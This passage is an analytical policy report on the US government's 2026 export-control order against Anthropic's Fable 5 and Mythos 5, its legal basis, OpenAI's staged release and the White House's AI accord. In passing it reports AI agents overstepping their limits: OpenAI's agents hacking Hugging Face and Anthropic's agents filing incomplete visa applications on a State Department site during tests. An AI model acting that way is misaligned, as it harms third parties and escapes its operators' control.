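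Officials also gave reasons that had little to do with the jailbreak. One told Axios that the model had to stay locked, perhaps for a few weeks, until the government had strengthened its own national-security systems. Another, single-source report linked the order to fears that a group connected with China had gained access to Mythos. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that Anthropic said nobody had raised this with it. These reasons call for different remedies, because a better classifier can block a jailbreak but can't repair a vulnerable government network.

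Hoefer, a government-relations strategist, describes two standards a government might apply when deciding whether to restrict a model. It could ask how much the model adds to what an adversary can already do, or it could restrict any model with a sensitive capability, however common that capability is. The first keeps controls rare but requires detailed knowledge of every rival model. The second is easier to administer, and Hoefer takes seriously the argument in its favor that a government cannot take back a capability once it has spread.

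Neither standard fits the order well if Amazon's findings were the only evidence. By Anthropic's figures, Fable 5 added almost nothing, and a rule against the capability itself should also have covered GPT-5.5. The order makes more sense if officials feared what else a jailbroken Fable 5 might do. Anthropic says the underlying model finds and exploits vulnerabilities better than any other model, and it had kept an earlier version from the public for that reason.

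### What Anthropic agreed to

The two sides talked daily for two weeks. Tom Brown, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief compute officer, met Lutnick and other senior officials. Amodei mostly stayed out of the talks, and people familiar with them said this reduced the friction (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*).

On 26 June, Lutnick partly lifted the order. He wrote that Anthropic could give Mythos 5 to more than 100 listed American companies and federal agencies, including their foreign employees, and that Anthropic's own foreign employees could use it again. The programme was still smaller than earlier in the month, when about 200 firms had been using Mythos models through Glasswing. Fable 5 remained under the original controls. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that Lutnick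 also reserved the right to change the list "at any time".

The department removed the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier with the government's help. It blocked the technique from Amazon's report in more than 99% of attempts, but it also interrupted ordinary programming work more often.

Anthropic announced four commitments to the government at the same time:

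- **Early access:** Officials can test important new models and their safeguards before a broad release, with Anthropic's technical staff working beside them.
- **Warnings:** The company will quickly report significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and share the new safeguards it builds in response.
- **Research:** It will set up teams to work on shared priorities and provide computing power for government testing.
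- **Common standards:** It will work with the government and other developers on a voluntary standard for security and evaluation.

It is unclear which of these the government demanded. Lutnick's letter of 26 June mentions only a commitment to work with officials on "protocols and standards and releases". Anthropic had already cooperated with the government on testing before release for nearly two years, so some of the programme was not new. Only the classifier directly addressed the stated complaint. The other changes concern future models and give officials a chance to object before customers depend on them.

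Anthropic also began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a scale for the severity of jailbreaks. It would score jailbreaks on how much they add to existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, and how easy they are to use and find. An agreed scale would have given both sides a common standard in June. But the first criterion is what Hoefer calls incremental risk. Anthropic's own case would have scored low on it, so officials who prefer to restrict capabilities outright have reason to want a different scale.

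### The law behind the letter

The Commerce Department's authority comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) carries out the law through the Export Administration Regulations, which cover civilian goods, software and technical information with possible military uses. BIS usually writes a rule listing a kind of item and the countries to which exporting it requires a licence.

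An "is informed" letter is quicker and lets one department stop a product within hours. BIS privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for a named export, and the requirement takes effect at once, without public consultation. Kessler said that such a letter does not need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy Departments, which review ordinary licence applications, and that there had been no interagency review of the Anthropic letter.

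BIS had often used these letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* called the letter to Anthropic unprecedented in breadth, because it covered every foreigner in the world and models not previously under export restrictions.

Lutnick cited two provisions. The first, section 4817(b)(1) of title 50 of the US Code, allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. An export-control expert told the Miami Herald that the department had never used this power. In Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), four House members, two from each party, asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public-notice process that the section requires before the department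 identifies an emerging technology. Kessler's testimony suggests that it did not follow at least the interagency part, although he maintained that the law did not require it for this kind of letter.

The other provision, section 744.22 of title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations, concerns exports that would help the military-intelligence services of certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Harvard Law Review found it an odd basis for an order against all foreigners, which cut off even Canadian programmers from Fable 5. In its letter, the department did not explain what military-intelligence use it had in mind. The reported fear of a China-linked group would fit this provision much better than Amazon's jailbreak does, but the government has not confirmed that fear.

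### Whether using a model online exports it

Even a properly issued letter can restrict only exports. Under the deemed-export rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national in the United States counts as an export to that person's home country. The order's legality therefore depends largely on whether Anthropic "releases" its technology when Fable 5 answers a foreign national's question.

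Three days after the order, Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, judged its legal basis at least plausible, and much stronger than the Pentagon's basis for calling Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The legal basis is clearest for a model's weights, which are the technology itself. Giving weights to a foreign employee is probably a release, a view also found in Harvard Law Review. But customers never receive the weights, so a control on weights alone would have left Fable 5 available to almost all its users.

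Rozenshtein therefore considered whether the model's answers might count as technology, which the regulations define as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item. Some tools for cyberattacks are controlled, so an answer that helps a foreigner build one might qualify. He thought it far from clear that general use of the model would, so the department would have to justify a complete ban as a precaution, arguing that Anthropic's classifiers could not be trusted to catch the dangerous answers. The legal case would then depend on the same disputed facts as the policy.

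Rozenshtein wrote before the letter became public, whereas Harvard Law Review had the letter's text. The text weakens his theory because it required a licence for the two models by name, without mentioning particular answers or saying which controlled items they might help to build.

The essay's main argument is that BIS's own rules distinguish access to technology from its release. In 2016, BIS explained that theoretical or potential access is not a release because it does not reveal the technology. BIS has also classed cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. Fable 5 users send messages and receive replies without seeing the model's weights, source code or design.

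The department's best answer is distillation, in which someone asks a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the replies. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese developers of copying its models this way, so it could hardly deny the danger. On this view, repeated access eventually gives away some of the technology. Harvard Law Review compares this to ordinary software. Programmers can sometimes reconstruct source code from object code, the version that a computer runs, but the deemed-export rule expressly excludes object code. By the same reasoning, it argues, the possibility of distillation should not make every conversation with a model a release.

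Many House members also seem to have thought that existing export controls did not cover foreigners' remote use of controlled American technology. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend the controls to such use, though the vote does not settle what the existing law means.

Anthropic might also have relied on an exception for widely disseminated software, but this would have been awkward to combine with its best argument, that users never receive the software. If a judge had rejected that argument, the company would have had to argue that it had distributed the software so widely that the regulations no longer applied.

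On the published text, Harvard Law Review's doubts about access are stronger than Rozenshtein's case for it, at least for foreign users inside the United States. But even a legally weak order can keep a model off the market for weeks. A judge might have hesitated to put a model that officials called dangerous back online while the case was pending, as the appeals court in Washington did over the Pentagon's designation.

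### Legion's lawsuit

Anthropic complied with the letter and did not challenge it in court, but one of its customers did. Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers, sued in federal court in Washington on 23 June. Some of its developers are Canadians working from Canada. The company claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), and argued that the department had exceeded its powers under the 2018 Act.

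CNA's *Legal tech firm sues US over order limiting foreign access* reported that Legion asked the court to set the order aside and said it would seek a preliminary order blocking enforcement in the meantime. Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", saying a small company could not catch up with competitors that had kept working. Its chief executive, Arthur Rothrock, also worried that the government could do the same to other developers, including OpenAI, according to Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*.

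The government removed the controls a week after Legion sued, and no ruling in *Legion LegalTech v. United States* is publicly known. Courts usually decline to rule on an order that is no longer in force, unless the government is likely to repeat it. Legion could cite Kessler's testimony to argue that a repeat is likely. When a congressman asked him what would make the next developer cooperate, he said companies now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

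The legal question therefore remains open, which favours the government. A developer that receives a similar letter cannot cite a judgment against the first one, and must decide within hours whether to ignore the letter and risk criminal penalties.

### What the order did not stop

The order restricted who could access two finished models. It did not forbid Anthropic from training another model, limit its computing power or require it to delete any weights. Customers kept access to Opus 4.8 and all the company's other models. American employees could lawfully keep using Fable 5 and Mythos 5 inside the company, including for research on their successors.

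The order barred Anthropic's foreign employees from accessing the models, and this was its only direct effect on development. Rozenshtein pointed out that the restriction might lock out some of the people needed to fix the problem. Lutnick's letter of 26 June ended it for Mythos 5 after two weeks, so it probably did little to slow Anthropic's research.

A longer order of this kind could do much more damage. Frontier developers employ many researchers who are neither American citizens nor permanent residents. If BIS barred them from accessing the weights of every model in training, the order would slow development considerably without prohibiting any training run. BIS would also have a stronger legal case than it did in June, because access to weights is much easier to justify treating as a release than a chat is. But the order would drive away foreign researchers whom America needs to stay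 ahead of China.

Reddie, who studies security policy at the University of California, Berkeley, observed that the models' weights had never left the country, so Anthropic could restore the service as soon as the controls ended.

### The staged release of GPT-5.6

While Fable 5 was offline, the administration also intervened in the release of OpenAI's next model. On 24 June, Sam Altman told his staff that the government had asked the company to limit the initial release of GPT-5.6 to a short list of trusted partners. Officials would be "approving access customer by customer during this preview period". The request came out of conversations with the Office of the National Cyber Director and the White House's science office, according to *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026).

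OpenAI agreed. It released a preview on 26 June to partners the government had approved, and planned to make the model more widely available within weeks. Lutnick allowed Mythos 5 to go to his own list of organisations the same day, so for a few days officials were choosing the customers for both companies' newest models. OpenAI complained that such reviews were not sustainable.

Stan called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. The intervention was milder than the Fable 5 order because OpenAI received a request rather than a licence requirement, faced no stated penalties, and did not have to withdraw a product people were already using. OpenAI still gave up an immediate public launch, though no law required it to.

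The difference between the companies then narrowed. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by mid-July the partner lists for both Glasswing and OpenAI's equivalent, Daybreak, needed government approval. The White House called participation voluntary, but CNBC's two sources disagreed. The June order helps explain why a company might not see such a request as voluntary. The president's separate executive order that month relied on developers to share models before release, and Kessler had told them what BIS could do if they did not.

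### Risk, cooperation or political favour

The administration issued a legal order to Anthropic but made a request to OpenAI. It may have judged Fable 5 more dangerous, or it may have used an order because Anthropic refused to cooperate. It may also have treated Anthropic more harshly because it disliked the company.

Risk may partly explain the order. Fable 5 was already in public use when Amazon reported the jailbreak, so each day of delay mattered more than it would for an unreleased model. It was also better known for its hacking abilities, largely because of Anthropic's own warnings about Mythos. But Rozenshtein reported that the government had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities. If GPT-5.5 could do everything in Amazon's report, as Anthropic says, risk alone does not explain why it stayed online.

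Cooperation explains more of the difference in method. Officials say they asked Anthropic first and used the letter when it refused, whereas OpenAI agreed. The government also lifted the controls as Anthropic worked with the department. But OpenAI received its request less than two weeks after the government had shown what could happen to a developer that refused, an example Anthropic didn't have. OpenAI might have refused too if it had been asked first.

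Political hostility may have made officials quicker to order the shutdown without being their reason for wanting one. Suspicion of a political motive is understandable, because the Pentagon was still fighting Anthropic in court and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth welcomed the export controls as proof that he had been right to throw the company out. Hegseth did not sign the letter, though, and his approval does not show why Lutnick did. A government determined to hurt Anthropic would also have had little reason to restore the company's best product in under three weeks, shortly before a stock-market listing.

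The House members asked for much of the evidence that could distinguish between these explanations. They asked whether the department had tested all models against the same standard and what the results were. If Fable 5 did much worse than GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 in the same tests, that would support the risk explanation. They also asked when officials first raised their concerns and whether Anthropic received the facts and a chance to fix the problem. A dated record of a clear request, a reasonable deadline and a refusal would support the cooperation explanation. A refusal would support it much less if Anthropic had only a few hours to respond and received the evidence only verbally.

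Internal messages would be the best evidence about political motives, as they were for Judge Lin in the Pentagon case. No comparable messages about the June order have become public, partly because the only known lawsuit against it came from a customer and the controls ended a week later.

The most informative comparison would be with a company that has the president's support and refuses a similar request. If the department sent that company the same letter, Anthropic's treatment would look like a consistent response to refusal. If the department let the company's model stay online despite a comparable jailbreak, political favour would be the likelier explanation for it. OpenAI agreed in June, so the administration never had to make that choice.

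## How President Trump's position moved between May and December 2026

The Trump administration has not yet had to choose between protecting a favoured developer and enforcing a request that the developer refused. But it decided several times in 2026 how much oversight the whole industry should accept, and those decisions show that Trump's support for fast development was not fixed. He rejected some proposals and signed others, including an order almost identical to one he had called off 12 days earlier.

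Trump had opposed AI oversight at the start of his second term. Three days after revoking Biden's AI order in January 2025, he signed another that effectively ended safety testing requirements, according to Platformer. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick dropped the word "safety" from the name of the government's AI testing body, now CAISI, and said officials had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation.

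Anthropic's Mythos model changed the administration's thinking in the spring of 2026. The White House decided that the model's hacking abilities were a national-security risk and opposed Anthropic's plan to extend access from about 50 companies to 120. Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, called this "a kind of ad hoc licensing process" for one model. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was almost as capable in tests by OpenAI and Britain's AI Security Institute, but officials did not examine its wider release as closely. In early May, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give CAISI early access to their models, and officials were discussing a formal review.

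### The order Trump called off on 21 May

Some officials wanted the review to be compulsory. Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, suggested a licensing system like the one for new drugs. Susie Wiles, the president's chief of staff, publicly rebuked him, saying Trump was not "in the business of picking winners and losers". By 19 May, when the White House began briefing companies, the review was voluntary, according to E&E News' *Trump’s big AI order could land as soon as Thursday*.

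The draft leaked, and Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* printed it in full. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would use a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models counted as "covered frontier models". Developers could then give the government access to such a model for up to 90 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Under another clause, nothing in this part of the order authorised a compulsory licence. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump AI Executive Order Will Likely Punt on Security Concerns*, reported that the draft deferred the decision on what officials would do if they found a model dangerous.

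OpenAI and Anthropic had indicated support, according to Kahn. Others in the industry reportedly wanted to cut the 90 days to 14. Executives were on their way to Washington for the signing when Trump cancelled it on 21 May. He told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and did not want anything to get in the way of the American lead over China.

Trump gave that reason in public, but accounts of who persuaded him rely on unnamed sources. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* reported that David Sacks, Elon Musk and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, all spoke to Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning. The Washington Post reported that their calls had convinced him. Musk replied that this was false, that he still did not know what was in the order, and that Trump had spoken to him only after declining to sign. *Who killed Trump's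 AI order?* (Pigman, 2026) reported that Meta likewise said Zuckerberg had spoken to Trump only afterwards.

The reports about Sacks are more detailed, and his public remarks support them. He had left his White House post in March but attended briefings on the order, where officials understood that he would not oppose it. According to Politico, he then told Trump that a voluntary review could work as a licence in practice, and that a later administration could easily make it compulsory. On his podcast that month, Sacks had conceded that the concerns about Mythos were legitimate, but said that pre-release approvals were "solving a problem that didn't really exist", because companies were already keeping such models from the public.

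Semafor's sources said the lobbying worked because the callers had sympathisers in the vice president's office and at the National Economic Council. The council's director had proposed licensing a week earlier, so officials disagreed within offices as well as between them.

Other explanations are less flattering. Politico also heard that the best-known chief executives could not attend the ceremony and would have sent deputies. One of Axios' sources said Trump "just hates regulation". If so, he may already have agreed with the callers.

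### The order Trump signed on 2 June

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 less than two weeks later. The official text, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), differs from the draft in only two important places. In the table, NIST is the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which houses CAISI, and CISA is the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency.

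| Clause | Draft of May | Order of 2 June |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose (section 1) | Promote innovation and security without "overly burdensome regulation" | Same |
| Government systems (section 2) | Agencies strengthen their defences; the Treasury sets up a clearinghouse for software flaws within 30 days | Same |
| Who designs the review (section 3) | The Treasury, NSA and CISA, after consulting the director of NIST and White House officials | Same, but they consult the Commerce Secretary, acting through the director of NIST |
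| Which models it covers (section 3a) | The NSA's director decides, using a classified test of hacking ability | Same |
| Early access (section 3b) | Up to 90 days before release to other trusted partners | Up to 30 days |
| Licensing (section 3c) | No authority for a compulsory licence to develop or release a model | Same |
| Crime (section 4) | The attorney general gives priority to cases of hacking with AI | Same |
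| General provisions (section 5) | No new rights that anyone can enforce in court | Same |

The signed order set a 30-day access period, shorter than the 90 days in the draft but longer than the 14 that companies reportedly wanted. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) took its title from this change. The 30 days end when a model is released to trusted partners, so a developer that tested with those partners for another month would give officials about two months before the public had the model. Rubin, Gass and colleagues (2026) noted in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* that agencies had until 1 August to design the voluntary system.

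The shorter voluntary review in June presumably still posed some threat to the lead over China, if the longer one had in May. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presented the order as a way to protect critical infrastructure and keep that lead. Trump may have objected only to the length of the review, since he had said in May that he was postponing the order. The other likely explanation is that different advisers influenced him. Transformer reported that Wiles, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, had revived the order, and that observers saw the signing as their victory over Sacks.

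Critics disagreed about whether the review was really voluntary. Dean Ball, who had worked in Trump's White House, thought the order prepared the ground for licensing and objected that the administration was classifying the details. Senator Bernie Sanders thought the order did "almost nothing to protect Americans". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the voluntarism a "continuing fiction" and warned that officials could use such open-ended orders to control much more than security, according to Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*.

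Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used export-control law to take Fable 5 offline, which made Ball and Thierer's suspicion look reasonable. The order's clause against licensing did not prevent this because it limits only what officials can do under its own section.

### The refusal to slow down in September

In July, 1,134 employees of AI laboratories signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter. In September the industry's leaders asked for much more than a review. Dario Amodei publicly called for slower development, and Sam Altman and Musk agreed with him.

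Trump answered Amodei within two days, on 13 September, from his resort in Doonbeg, Ireland. "We can put guardrails, we can do this and that," he said, but he blamed "negative forces" for raising dangers that he said would not happen. He again cited the lead over China as his reason. *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that three days earlier he had dismissed the fear that AI might cause human extinction. He also called warnings about AI a "hoax" several times, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*.

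These remarks are better evidence than the reports from May because Trump made them to reporters himself. They also suggest that he does not simply do what his allies in the industry want. In May, Musk reportedly helped to stop an order far milder than a slowdown. In September, Musk sided with those asking for a slowdown, and Trump still refused.

### The White House accord of 29 September

Sixteen days after Doonbeg, Trump accepted a proposal that left oversight to the companies. He met technology executives at the White House and signed a one-page accord with six of them: Amodei, Musk, Zuckerberg, Sundar Pichai of Google, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Each company promised four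 layers of control:

- **Internal controls** to monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and to stop it from hacking or entering other systems "in unintended ways".
- **An internal team** to check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- **An independent external auditor or evaluator** to make its own assessment of the controls.
- **An independent committee of the board** to oversee the controls and receive reports from the internal team and the auditor.

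ABP Live's *Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence’ AI Accord* quotes Trump as saying he was seeing "tremendous self-policing". He called the accord "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution", but nobody can enforce it in court. According to its text, quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, it may later "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

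Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor and no testing method. Each company can therefore choose who examines it and has a large say in what counts as passing, at least until the signatories agree on the shared standards they promised to develop. Amodei had wanted evaluators to have nearly the same access as an employee, but the accord requires an independent assessment and lets each company decide how much access to give.

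*White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes the accord as a move in the opposite direction from the White House's June order, towards lighter regulation. This is true of who checks the models, since the June order gave that job to government agencies and the September accord gave it to auditors hired by the companies. But the accord is broader in other ways. Its signatories promised to monitor their models during training as well, whereas the June review concerns access shortly before release. The accord also covers biological and chemical threats and alignment, in addition to the hacking covered by the June review.

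On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" wherever the law allows, and to propose a federal definition within 60 days. He mentioned that he might set up a ten-member committee on AI safety, without saying who would sit on it or what it could do.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump announced a larger body, the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. He said it would coordinate the federal effort "to ensure that America continues to lead the World", according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The force reports to Trump and Wiles.

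Press reports have given more detail about the force's charter than the White House has. According to Hindustan Times, the force has 120 days to report on AI's risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible harm from excessive regulation. Counted from the announcement, the deadline is 1 February 2027. Under the charter, the force will reportedly also consider whether the law should require laboratories to tell the government about security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to get round their safeguards.

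Such a duty would be new, but narrower than the one Trump abolished in 2025. Biden's order made companies report large training runs while they were still planning them. Under the reported charter, officials would hear about incidents after they happened.

The appointments are consistent with Trump favouring the AI industry but not every company in it. The three vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, the FTC chairman who suspected AI companies of seeking regulation to keep out competitors; Emil Michael, who wrote the Pentagon's memo against Anthropic; and Scott Kupor, who heads the government's personnel office. Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth are members. Sacks and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, take part from outside the government.

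Clayton has sounded firmer than Trump. In an interview on 17 October he said the public wanted the government to be "the cop on the beat", and that a company was responsible if its product hacked a website. MeriTalk reported that he cited a recent case in which Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during tests between May and August. Clayton said officials had immediately told the company to help those affected and prevent a repeat. He also said the government should be informed at each step without "holding people back".

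House Democrat Lori Trahan said the force lacked a durable strategy authorised by Congress, and her colleague Josh Gottheimer questioned whether it would produce anything beyond publicity. Trump's revocation of Biden's AI order supports Trahan's objection.

### The dates set on 3 December

The accord had no timetable until 3 December, when members of the force met representatives of the six signatories. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, attended for Musk's company. CNA summarised the dates in the White House's statement:

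| Deadline | What the companies undertook |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for putting internal controls into effect |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum standards for those controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim" to hold a meeting of the independent board committee to review compliance |

These dates make the accord easier to check, because after 31 December anyone can ask a company who its auditor is. It will be harder to judge whether the controls are any good, because the companies help write the minimum standards. CNA's summary mentions no penalty for missing a date and no discussion of the limits on training and capability that Amodei and Altman had called for three days earlier.

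Trump's own view had apparently not changed. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?*, a Czech report on the meeting, said that he did not share the fear of losing control of AI and that he maintained nobody could slow its development.

### What seems to have moved the policy

Mythos is the best-supported explanation for the June order. The administration had spent more than a year dismantling safety testing and began to plan a review only after the model appeared. Even Sacks, who opposed the review, agreed that the model was a real concern. The order's classified test also supports this explanation, because it covers only hacking ability, not biological weapons or loss of control.

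The summer's incidents also influenced the accord. Its signatories promised to stop models from hacking "in unintended ways", which is what OpenAI's agents had done to Hugging Face, and Clayton publicly linked the visa applications to his plans for incident reporting. But Trump had known about the Hugging Face attack for weeks when he refused a slowdown at Doonbeg. The incidents appear to have changed which safeguards he would accept, but not his opposition to a slowdown.

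The evidence that polling influenced Trump is weaker. Kahn reported a survey of Republican voters in which 79% wanted the government to test models before release and 87% wanted it to have the power to block those that threatened national security. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such rules, published the survey the day after Trump cancelled the May order, so it cannot explain that decision. The survey might have helped to revive the order, as might a letter from Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon and more than 60 other conservatives, who wanted the government to test and approve powerful models. But if voters' opinions had been decisive, Trump would have had more reason to adopt the more popular measure, the power to block models, than the voluntary testing he chose. The accord came five weeks before the midterm elections, but the administration kept working on it after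 the vote, which suggests that it was more than a campaign gesture.

Divisions among advisers probably best explain the timing in May and June. Trump changed his decision within 12 days, while the models, public opinion and China stayed much the same. Agencies were also divided, with the Commerce Department and the intelligence agencies each wanting to be in charge of testing, according to The Washington Post. CAISI's experts do not necessarily have access to classified information, which was an argument for the NSA. The signed order gave the NSA the main decision and added the Commerce Secretary to the officials the designers must consult. This account relies largely on anonymous officials, who had reasons to exaggerate their own side's influence.

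Trump cited China when he refused in May and again in September, and he put American leadership first when he announced the Super Intelligence Force. His decisions suggest that he accepts oversight as long as developers control their own schedules. The cancelled order doesn't fit this pattern neatly because it was also voluntary, although a 90-day review might have put strong pressure on release dates. The 18-day withdrawal of Fable 5 is a clearer exception, because his administration was willing to stop a single product it considered dangerous even while he refused to slow the industry.

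### Power over a training run

None of these steps gave the government the power to stop a training run. The June order says that its review creates no authority to require a licence to develop or release a model. The accord covers training, but the company itself runs the controls, hires the auditor and appoints the board committee. The Super Intelligence Force can only make recommendations. The reported idea of compulsory incident reports would need further action to become binding, and even then would give officials information but no right to halt anything.

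Officials would also have to know about a training run or an internal model in time to act. Dave Kasten, who works on AI policy, called the 30-day review a "reasonable compromise" but thought internal deployment was the bigger question. In a comment that Transformer reprinted, he wrote that Anthropic had been using Mythos internally for about a month before the government knew of it. The June order lets a developer consult the government about a model still under development, but the developer decides whether and when.

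## What happened when AI companies asked for regulation

AI developers were asking for regulation three years before the June 2026 order invited them to show officials their models early. In *AI 2027*, the companies that ask for regulation have fallen behind, and the president protects the leading company from them. Between 2023 and 2026, however, most requests came from companies that were leading or close to it, although the same companies also opposed several bills. Their requests may still have been self-interested, because a leading company can profit from regulation too.

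### How a company can gain from a rule that binds it

In 1983 the economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman described a strategy they called raising rivals' costs. A dominant company can gain from a measure that raises its own costs if the measure hurts its competitors more. The competitors then charge more or sell less, which lets the dominant company raise its price. The dominant company gains overall if its price rises by more than its average cost.

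Small American coal mines used more labour per ton than large, mechanised ones, so a high industry-wide wage hurt them more. One small operator accused the miners' union and the big companies of agreeing on such a wage to drive small mines out of business. The dispute reached the Supreme Court in 1965 as *United Mine Workers v. Pennington*. The case gave its name to the rule that companies may generally lobby together for a law, even if they want it to hurt their competitors. AI developers can therefore ask Congress together for a slowdown, even if agreeing on one among themselves would risk an antitrust suit.

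Another economist, Bruce Yandle, explained in the same year why such laws find support. Baptists backed bans on Sunday alcohol sales because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers gained too, because the bans closed their legal competitors for a day. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for a law that suited both groups. The investor Marc Andreessen applied the idea to AI in 2023, but a single AI company can be both Baptist and bootlegger. The two motives favour different laws, because a law that closed the legal shops without reducing drinking would satisfy only the bootlegger.

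#### A fixed cost for a large and a small company

Suppose complying with a law on testing and audits costs each covered developer $50 million a year, regardless of the developer's size. This figure and the others in the example are assumptions.

| | Large company | Small company |
|---|---|---|
| Annual revenue | $50 billion | $500 million |
| Compliance cost | $50 million | $50 million |
| Cost as a share of revenue | 0.1% | 10% |

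If the small company's profit is 10% of revenue, the law eliminates that profit. The large company also loses $50 million. If it keeps 40 cents of each extra dollar of sales as profit, it needs $125 million in new sales to recover that loss. That is a quarter of the small company's revenue, so if the small company closes and the large one picks up more than a quarter of its sales, the large company gains from the law.

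Exempting the small company changes the result, because the large one then pays $50 million and gains no customers. Costs that grow with a developer's size also weaken the strategy. For example, OpenAI's new monitoring used computing power in proportion to how much model use it covered.

#### A 75-day delay for everyone or only for the leader

Suppose the leading American developer is 90 days ahead of its nearest American rival and 180 days ahead of a Chinese developer. All three advance at the same speed, and a delay stops a company's progress for 75 days. American law does not bind the Chinese developer.

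| Rule | Lead over the American rival | Lead over the Chinese developer |
|---|---|---|
| No delay | 90 days | 180 days |
| All American developers wait 75 days | 90 days | 105 days |
| Only the leader waits 75 days | 15 days | 105 days |

A rival gains a lot if the government delays only the leading company, but nothing if it delays both. When both are delayed, the leader keeps its place at home but loses ground to China. A leading company therefore has a commercial reason to ask for common rules and chip export controls together, as Anthropic does.

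A rule that applies to every company can still put the leader at a temporary disadvantage if each company's wait begins when it reaches a set capability. With a 90-day lead and a 75-day wait, the leader would reach that level on day 0 and wait until day 75 while its rival kept working. The rival would reach the same level on day 90 and begin its own wait, by then only 15 days' work behind. The leader would regain its 90-day lead on day 165, but it might have lost customers in the meantime.

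### Musk's pause and Altman's licence

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. Elon Musk signed it. He had incorporated xAI less than two weeks earlier and announced the company that July.

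The same limit would have applied to every company, but only those near GPT-4's level would have had to stop. xAI had no model yet, so it could have hired researchers, bought chips and trained its first models while OpenAI waited. Musk may not have signed for that reason, since he had warned about AI for years and many signatories had no company to protect. His signature is still the closest real counterpart to the request in *AI 2027*. OpenAI continued its work, and no government imposed a moratorium.

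Sam Altman, by contrast, asked a Senate subcommittee for an agency that would license AI development above a certain level of capability and could revoke licences. He did so on 16 May 2023, when OpenAI was clearly ahead. OpenAI would have needed a licence before almost anyone else, but any company trying to catch up would have needed one too. IBM, which had no model near GPT-4's level, said at the same hearing that it preferred rules for particular uses of AI.

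Congress did not pass a licensing law. OpenAI and six other companies gave the White House voluntary safety commitments in July, and Biden issued his reporting order in October.

On 8 May 2025, Altman told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous" for American leadership. OpenAI was still among the leaders, but several competitors had come much closer, so a delay would have been riskier for it than in 2023. The new administration was also hostile to safety rules. A president's attitude may therefore influence what companies ask for as well as what they get.

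### SB 1047, the bill that divided the companies

California's SB 1047 was the first serious test of whether companies that favoured regulation in general would support a particular bill. It covered models that cost at least $100 million and took 10²⁶ computing operations to train, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. Developers would have had to submit safety plans to the state attorney general and be able to switch off models they controlled. They could also have been liable for harm, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024).

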